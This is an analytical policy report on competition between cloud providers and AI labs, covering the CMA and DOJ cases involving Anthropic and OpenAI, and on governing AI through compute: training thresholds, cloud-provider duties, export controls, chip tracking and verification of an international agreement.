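The CMA can review a deal only if it gives one company influence or control over another and also passes a size test. Around the time of the Anthropic cases, a deal passed if the company receiving the investment had UK sales above £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA also has a time limit, generally four months from the deal or from when the important facts became public.

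All three of the best-known partnerships fell outside these limits, for different reasons.

| Partnership and date of decision | Influence or control | Test of size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | Failed on both sales and share |
| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic, November 2024 | Google had too little influence | Failed on sales; share not decided |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | High influence since 2019, but no control | Not decided |

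The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves open whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had argued that the two companies couldn't plausibly have a quarter of the market for AI models because the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors. That was a fair point about the legal test, but most of those competitors' models were far from the frontier, so the count is weak evidence of competition there.

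Anthropic would easily meet the sales test today. The £70 million limit is about $90 million, or 0.13% of Anthropic's recent sales of $67 billion a year. Even if the limit were several times higher, a new deal that gave a provider influence over Anthropic would almost certainly be big enough to review.

In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not find that Google had influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. It could advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but so could other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon and sold Claude in several places. The companies' internal documents showed that most of their contact was about technical matters. Using more than one supplier therefore seems to have helped Anthropic stay free of Google's influence, which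 helped Google avoid a longer investigation.

The Microsoft case shows a weakness in the law. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA didn't think the 2019 deal worth investigating, since OpenAI sold nothing in the UK then. By the time ChatGPT had made the partnership important, it was too late to investigate that deal, and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control.

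OpenAI at first told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Microsoft had neither material influence over it nor control of it. It later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its hold over five critical inputs, which the CMA did not name in its published decision. The partnership loosened during the 15-month investigation. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI seek some compute elsewhere, and the CMA relied on this change in deciding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA also said its decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

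TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suggested government pressure to promote economic growth had shaped the decision. It came one day after the formal merger inquiry opened, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had been collecting evidence since December 2023. The CMA's reasoning also fits later events, as OpenAI kept looking for other suppliers and won the right to use them.

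Regulators could judge early deals more strictly. But a regulator reviewing Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI would have had to foresee ChatGPT, and blocking the deal might have prevented ChatGPT from being built.

#### Google's stake in Anthropic

The US Justice Department tried to end a cloud provider's investment in an AI lab as part of an antitrust case about internet search. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market. That November, the department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, because AI products might compete with search. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money.

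In March 2025 the US Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic and asked for advance notice of future AI investments instead. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies, announced that September, did not require Google to sell the stake, but barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The case was about search, so the court didn't decide whether Google's stake weakens competition between AI labs.

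### Rivals, prices and the cost of entry

Below the frontier, the evidence is fairly reassuring that these ties are not badly harming competition. Serious harm would probably lead to few alternatives and high prices. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and prices for processing text have fallen steeply, though partly because serving has become cheaper.

Smaller cloud companies have grown too. CoreWeave supplies OpenAI, and Anthropic has signed large contracts with Nscale and Lambda. At the end of 2025, companies other than the five hyperscalers, including Chinese companies and xAI, held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, nearly as much as the whole world had a year earlier (about 6.7 million). But the hyperscalers grew faster, so the other companies' share of the world's AI compute fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% by the end of 2025.

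Entry at the frontier is another matter. The next generation of training runs could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each. If the final run is still only about a tenth of a lab's development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, then

total development compute = $1 billion to $10 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion to $100 billion

A new company would have to raise that money before it had a leading model to sell. It could save a lot by copying published methods or starting from an open model, but then it would probably release its model a few months late. That would hurt its sales, because customers move quickly to new models.

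Many companies sell slightly older models, but very few sell the newest ones. The main reason is the cost of the newest models, and partnerships with cloud providers have probably increased the number of companies that can afford it. The partnerships could still harm competition by keeping that number low, if providers reserve money and machines for labs they already partly own. Market evidence can't rule this out, because nobody can observe the labs that would otherwise have started.

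### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends that money and $6 billion from its own customers on the provider's machines, which cost the provider $9 billion to supply. The provider reports

sales = $10 billion + $6 billion = $16 billion

profit = $16 billion − $9 billion = $7 billion

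But its cash has fallen, because it paid out the investment as well:

change in cash = $16 billion − $9 billion − $10 billion = −$3 billion

The cloud provider owns $10 billion of the lab's shares, which may not turn out to be worth that much. Outside customers paid for only 37.5% of the provider's sales.

Now suppose the lab's customers halve their spending and the provider decides not to invest again. The lab has only $3 billion to spend, so the provider's sales fall by $13 billion, although the lab's customers cut their spending by only $3 billion. The lab's shares also lose value, and if the provider borrowed to build the data centre, its lenders may lose money.

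The International Monetary Fund is concerned about linked losses of this kind. Contracts already create some of these links. For example, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying for its chips.

The usual reply is that the demand is real. Microsoft's investment now accounts for little of what OpenAI pays Microsoft. Amazon's investments in Anthropic equal about 16% of the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Google's equal about 19% of the minimum promised to Google. Most of the money for these contracts must therefore come from customers or other investors.

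This is a good answer to the charge that the sales are fake, but real demand can still be too small to pay for the contracts. Anthropic's largest compute contracts will eventually cost more each year than it now earns in sales. If its sales stop growing, the suppliers will lose both a large customer and part of the value of their shares in Anthropic.

Circular financing can also weaken competition between clouds. A provider with idle machines in effect gets a lab's shares cheaply, so it can outbid an ordinary investor. A small cloud company may offer cheaper machines and still lose the contract because it can't invest billions in the lab. The CMA saw a similar risk with cloud credits that smaller providers can't match.

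### Remedies

Interoperability is the remedy furthest along, but it would help ordinary cloud customers much more than labs. A retailer with its records on Azure benefits if it can move them for free. A lab's bigger problem is that its models run on particular chips, and spare chips are scarce. The CMA expects AI coding tools to make switching less work, which should help both groups.

Limits on exclusivity would address the labs' problem more directly, but a ban might have stopped Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Exclusivity was part of what Microsoft paid for, at a time when few companies would have risked $1 billion on OpenAI. A time limit of perhaps three years would let a provider earn something for taking the risk, but end the restriction before the lab became important. Authorities could also allow exclusive supply of compute but forbid a provider to keep a lab's models off other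 clouds, since that restriction does more harm to outsiders.

A less burdensome remedy is to require disclosure. Google first signed its side agreement with Anthropic, which includes Google's right to advise Anthropic's managers, in October 2022, but the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. If companies had been required to report such agreements to regulators, the CMA would have known sooner. Publishing every term could weaken competition by letting cloud companies see each other's prices. Confidential reporting avoids this, though smaller rivals would then learn little about the agreements.

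Separating cloud businesses from model businesses would be the most drastic step. A cloud company would then have no models of its own to favour or to improve with a lab's secrets. But Google would have to give up DeepMind, which would need to rent computing power, as OpenAI does, and would lose the cheap chips that help it compete. Forcing providers to sell their shares in outside labs would be simpler, and less harmful now that large labs can raise money from the public. However, it would not affect the contracts for compute, which matter more to Anthropic than the providers' non-voting shares.

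Governments could instead provide compute themselves. The UK's publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s, or about 0.5% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A programme with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $4.2 billion at $42,000 each. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, but would be only 8% the size of Anthropic's 2025 fleet.

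A government purchase of computing power would be very useful to universities and small companies, which could test ideas at a scale they can't afford now. It wouldn't create a new frontier lab unless the government gave most of the machines to one developer and kept paying for new ones. The purchase would also add to demand for chips during a shortage, so some of the public compute would use chips that other buyers would otherwise have gotten.

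## Can governments steer AI by controlling compute?

Governments can buy compute for AI developers, but they can also use it to limit what developers do. They can make developers report large training runs, keep chips out of certain countries, or require cloud providers to check who is renting their machines. Policy researchers call this compute governance. It is appealing because the chips that train AI models are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

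### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI by controlling compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows how they rate the main ingredients of an AI model on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the ingredient, whether it can be denied to a particular user, whether it can be measured, and whether only a few companies supply it.

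| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Easy to deny | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large training runs are easy to detect because they need large buildings. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 145 megawatts, and analysts can find sites of that size on satellite images. A better training method is harder to detect because it may be a few hundred lines of code, and an outsider would have to read a lab's software to know that the lab was using it.

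A seller can refuse to ship a chip, and a chip that one lab is using is unavailable to others. But data and algorithms can be copied without taking anything from their owner. A law against sharing them might mostly hold back people who obey it, while criminals and foreign rivals kept copying.

Chips have known speeds, so a regulator who counts them can calculate their total computing power. Data is harder to measure because a page of careful mathematics may teach a model more than a page of advertising. The value of an algorithm is unknown until somebody tests it. Skilled people are the hardest to measure, and governments have much less right to restrict where people work or what they think about.

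Finally, a few companies control the supply of chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google's and Amazon's chips now compete with Nvidia's, but all three companies still depend on TSMC to manufacture their chips.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who can build advanced AI, to direct computing power towards beneficial uses, and to cut off developers who break the rules. They want governments to control training as well as use, because use is hard to police. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but needs only a few to run. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, a government has little hope of finding every copy.

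The ratings are judgements, and they compare compute only with the alternatives. A high score for compute doesn't show that any particular control works.

### Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on the developer. The developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, whereas tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists. An inspector can check the total afterwards against records of chip use.

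The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under this report's earlier assumptions, a training run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for about three days and cost about $14 million. Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must follow rules on documentation and copyright. Above it, they must also assess the model's risks, have testers try to make it misbehave, protect it from hackers and report serious incidents, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Meta's Llama 3 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the threshold.

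The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's recent sales of $67 billion a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

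The Commission has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act, but Meta has not.

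American measures set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that size, but the order is no longer in force. California's law on frontier models uses the same threshold, and according to the text published by CounselStack, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

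Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Companies that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model would have to publish information about it, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside verifiers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

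The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the computation used in training, while lawmakers care about danger. Most of 2026's Claude models, for example, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they are not "frontier models" under California law. The law may still cover Anthropic, since a company becomes a "frontier developer" by starting even one training run above the threshold. But the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the smaller models.

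### Duties on cloud providers

A compute threshold works only if somebody can tell when a developer has crossed it. Governments now rely mostly on what developers report, although a developer may have reasons to understate its compute use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers check, much as airlines already verify passengers' identities and banks keep customer records for the authorities.

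"Governing Through the Cloud" describes four jobs for a cloud provider. The provider would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify who the customers are and roughly what they are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Providers could do much of this with information they already have. Suppose a customer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill shows about 69 million chip-hours, and at an H100's top speed of 10^15 operations a second

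largest possible run = 69 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

At 40% of top speed, the customer would have reached about 10^26 operations. The provider can therefore tell from the bill that the customer may have crossed the American threshold, and data on how hard the chips worked would narrow the estimate. Heim and colleagues think providers could also learn to tell training from inference. The two look different from outside because a training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data at a steady rate, while inference rises and falls with customers' demand.

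To check what data a customer used or whether it ran a safety test, a cloud provider would need access to the customer's code, or new "confidential computing" methods that let the customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

A lab with several suppliers is harder to monitor. One large pre-training run normally happens at one site, so one provider would see it. But a lab can generate training data on Amazon's chips, pre-train on Google's and do reinforcement learning on Nvidia's, so someone would have to add up the different providers' records. Developers could also move their work to countries without such rules, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

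#### The November 2026 rule

Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The order is no longer in force, but a new American rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, brings back part of the idea as an export control.

The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they may not buy. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic,

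1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26. The rule therefore restricts even amounts of computing far smaller than a frontier lab needs. It counts data centres that work together "as a unified whole" as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by training one model on 700 chips in each of ten connected sites.

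Data centres are responsible for checking their customers. Exporters have to keep records of how a foreign data centre does this and who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers already installed chips that a data centre later starts renting to a restricted customer. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

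The rule's legal basis is doubtful enough that a company could reasonably challenge it in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it the power it now claims. The House passed that bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but it has not become law.

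The rule also does not cover American labs, so if OpenAI or Anthropic trained a very large model on an American cloud, the government would not learn of it from these checks.

### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls deny compute more directly. The United States requires licences to sell advanced chips abroad and bars sales of the best ones to China. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. It makes exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates and dropped an earlier control on exporting the weights of powerful models.

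US policy on chip exports to China has moved back and forth. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips had roughly 11 times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. Nvidia has since stopped the sales.

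Congress may soon remove much of the administration's discretion. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
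- The Match Act would further limit the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML can sell to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

Smuggling is the main weakness of these controls. It had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. American officials know of at least some of the channels. A senator's office cited reports of eight or more networks with deals above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

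Enforcement is slow, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore-based company rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only in late November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had made the case famous.

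#### Proving where a chip is

Tracking could make smuggling much harder. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = reply time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres, which would fit a data centre just across the border in Malaysia. If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless someone extracts the secret key that identifies it and puts the key in another device.

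The chip industry's trade association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has now said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for locating chips, which is strong evidence that tracking is feasible.

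How well the law would work depends on the details. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reads the version that a House committee passed in March as letting the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of electronic tracking. Smugglers who know when inspectors are coming could move the chips beforehand. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and millions of chips will have left the factory by then.

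Export controls slow China's labs, but even perfect controls would not restrict what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train, because these leading labs are American. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, the supply chain would be less concentrated, and it would be harder for governments to steer AI by controlling compute.

### Verifying an international agreement

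A government worried about AI in general might want its own labs and its rivals' labs to slow down together. Labs could publish audited logs of their compute use, but rival states would want evidence they could check themselves.

Barnett describes how an agreement could work:

1. States ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
2. They move all but small clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
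3. They track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
4. Devices or software at the data centres check that nobody is doing a banned run.
5. States restrict research that would let people build dangerous models below the limit.
6. Each state lets the others verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models, which would limit the economic cost. No such agreement exists, and Barnett doesn't expect leaders to accept the inspections today.

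The closest precedent is nuclear arms control. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. But AI chips are harder to inspect than missiles, because the same chip can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a banned model. The tools for telling these uses apart are still prototypes, and they would have to resist tampering by a state. If inspectors couldn't trust the tools, the fallback would be to switch the chips off and check that they stayed off, which would forfeit the revenue from the chips.

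Secret military data centres are also hard to monitor, since few states would let a rival's inspectors in. Satellite pictures, power supplies and purchase records could reveal a large hidden site, but probably not a small one.

An agreement signed before any lab has trained a model that can do dangerous things only has to control training, but one signed afterwards would have to cover monitoring of every cluster able to run the model. This is because no known method can prove that a lab has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

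### How better methods erode a threshold

Every one of these instruments has the same problem. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor a every year, the need after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ a^t

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP today to reach some dangerous ability, and that needs fall sixfold a year, as one recent estimate suggests. Two years later, a developer could reach the same ability with

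10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below both the EU and American thresholds. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, and the table shows how much the answer depends on the rate. The chip counts assume H100s running at 40% of top speed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Run needed after two years | H100s to finish it in 90 days | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
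| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 3,600 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 9 | 7 months |

The same run today would take about 32,000 H100s. In the middle row, a developer could rent enough chips after two years for about $4 million at 2024 prices. In the bottom row, a single server rack would be enough, and no government could watch every server rack. Sixty-fold is at the high end of the estimates, though, and most in the earlier comparison were between 2.5 and 6.

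Someone with 900 chips may also gain less than the table suggests, because the largest pre-training gains up to 2023 came from methods that help most at large scale. Frontier labs keep many of their best methods secret, which slows the spread of those methods but makes it harder for a regulator to know when a threshold is out of date.

Barnett's own answer to erosion is to restrict research, the fifth item on the list. Any halt longer than a few months would probably need such restrictions. Inspectors might keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is possible while only a small number of people can advance the frontier. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

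### Compute that simple counts miss

The number of operations used to train a model can be a misleading measure of its ability. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with people from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI points out that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, the number of pre-training operations was a decent guide to a model's ability.

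Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little extra compute, which makes compute thresholds less reliable. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute to train than GPT-4o, yet its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%. If a lab pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds a tenth as much reasoning training, the total is 8.8 × 10^25, so the model stays under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP despite a large jump in ability. This gap should partly close by itself under laws that count reasoning training, as California's does, because labs have been increasing that training very quickly and it will become a larger share of the total.

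Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", is harder to deal with. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. A law that counts only the student's training ignores most of the compute behind its abilities. When one lab trains both models, the teacher's compute is still counted separately. But a different company that trained a student on the teacher's answers could stay far below the threshold.

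Models also write training data for other models and grade their attempts in reinforcement learning. Microsoft used about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget to generate data, partly with a stronger model from OpenAI. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, but not the compute used to train the models that do the grading. The Biden order didn't count either.

A training threshold also leaves out whatever improves a model after training, such as a larger token budget, web search or programming tools.

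### What controls on compute can still do

Lowering the threshold every year is the simplest response, but the threshold would eventually cover the small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave alone, to protect privacy and ordinary research. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, the American threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 operations in two years. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which serves universities, could complete a run of that size in about 15 days.

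Lawmakers can also combine compute with other tests. The European Commission can already classify a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above that threshold. The FRONTIER Act would put heavier duties on companies that also have large revenue and spending. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts the top tier at more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of qualifying spending. Company-wide tests are much harder to avoid than limits on single training runs. A spending test would cover Anthropic, for example, however small its individual runs were.

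Reliable tests of what models can do would be a better guide for regulators than compute, but current benchmarks often miss important abilities. Developers also have to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then someone could steal it. Compute is useful as an early filter for deciding which models to test first. Epoch AI supports this use, arguing that the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

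This defence works for a rule meant to find the frontier, which needs only a sensible threshold and regular updates because better methods help large developers as well as small ones. It is weak for a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everybody's hands, which fails once the ability takes little compute to reach. On the sixfold trend, a lab that needed 10^26 FLOP to reach the ability would have about two years before somebody with 900 chips could match it. Governments could use that time to strengthen defences, for example by fixing the software flaws that the first model found. The delay helps much less with dangers that nobody can defend against in two years.

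Some people reply that governments can track whole fleets even when they can't see single runs. That is true for large fleets, since five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. It is much less reassuring about small ones. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025, the missing 0.1% would be

20,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000 H100-equivalents

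If those chips were in one place and ran at 40% of top speed, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in about five months. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, after two years they could train an equally capable model in four days. China already has about 33 times as many smuggled chips, although these are scattered among many owners.

Evading compute controls by scattering chips across many sites may become easier, because AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train one model over slow links. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training creates, though a skilled opponent might disguise it.

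Tracking compute is far better at showing that a state or company has the capacity to compete at the frontier than at proving that no one is doing a hidden training run. Evidence of capacity could be enough for an agreement among a few large developers, but a permanent worldwide ban would require ruling out hidden runs and would get harder to enforce every year.

### Cloud providers as agents of the regulator

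Requiring cloud providers to check their customers would give new powers to companies that already have a financial stake in the labs or compete with them. Google would report on Anthropic, a company it has invested in and a rival to its own lab, DeepMind. SpaceX would report on a tenant that competes with Grok. Banks also monitor their paying customers, but they seldom compete with a customer's main product.

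These ties give providers conflicting incentives. A provider that enforced a rule by cutting off a lab would lose rental income and might reduce the value of its shares in the lab, so it has a reason to overlook violations. A provider with a competing model would benefit from the lab's trouble, so it has a reason to be strict. It could also threaten to report the lab during price negotiations.

Heim and colleagues expect the duties to have little effect on competition, because they would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But those customers are the frontier labs, where the conflict of interest is worst. Their better point is that providers already hold most of the necessary data for billing. Amazon would learn little about Anthropic from having to report total chip-hours, but a great deal from having to inspect what a job is for.

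Governments could therefore leave providers to keep records and verify identities, and let a public body decide who has broken a rule and whether to cut anyone off. The public body could also check companies that use their own machines. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, but if DeepMind trained a model on Google's chips, Google would be reporting on itself, and only an outside inspector could check its reports.

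### The risk of concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the dangers of their own proposal. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which might benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

Some measures would concentrate the industry further. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them to the cloud, because chips are easier to track in a few large data centres. That would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft more customers who can't leave, while competition authorities are trying to reduce their dominance. This concentration also makes compute more expensive to rent.

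Government power is a bigger worry, because a government that can switch off a lab's compute for safety reasons could also do it for other reasons. Anthropic kept its suppliers during the Pentagon dispute, when the order against it had little legal force. If the government had had a working legal procedure for cutting off compute, those suppliers might have been forced to drop Anthropic.

Ordinary politics can also distort the controls. Lau and colleagues describe how the administration agreed to H200 sales to China after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and how the approved buyers included firms with ties to blacklisted companies. Other countries have reason to be uneasy, since even a Malaysian data centre with no American owner now needs Washington's permission to buy advanced chips and to rent many of them to a Chinese customer. If enough governments resent this, they will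 look for chips that Washington doesn't control.

Sastry and colleagues propose that governments exempt small-scale computing, use methods that protect privacy, review the controls regularly, and use advance restrictions only for risks that they can't deal with after the harm is done. They also want companies to be able to challenge decisions through proper procedures. For the most dangerous training runs, chips could be designed to start only when several parties approve, so that no single government or company could authorize a run alone. Any one of those parties could also block a run, and they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a good reason to do so.
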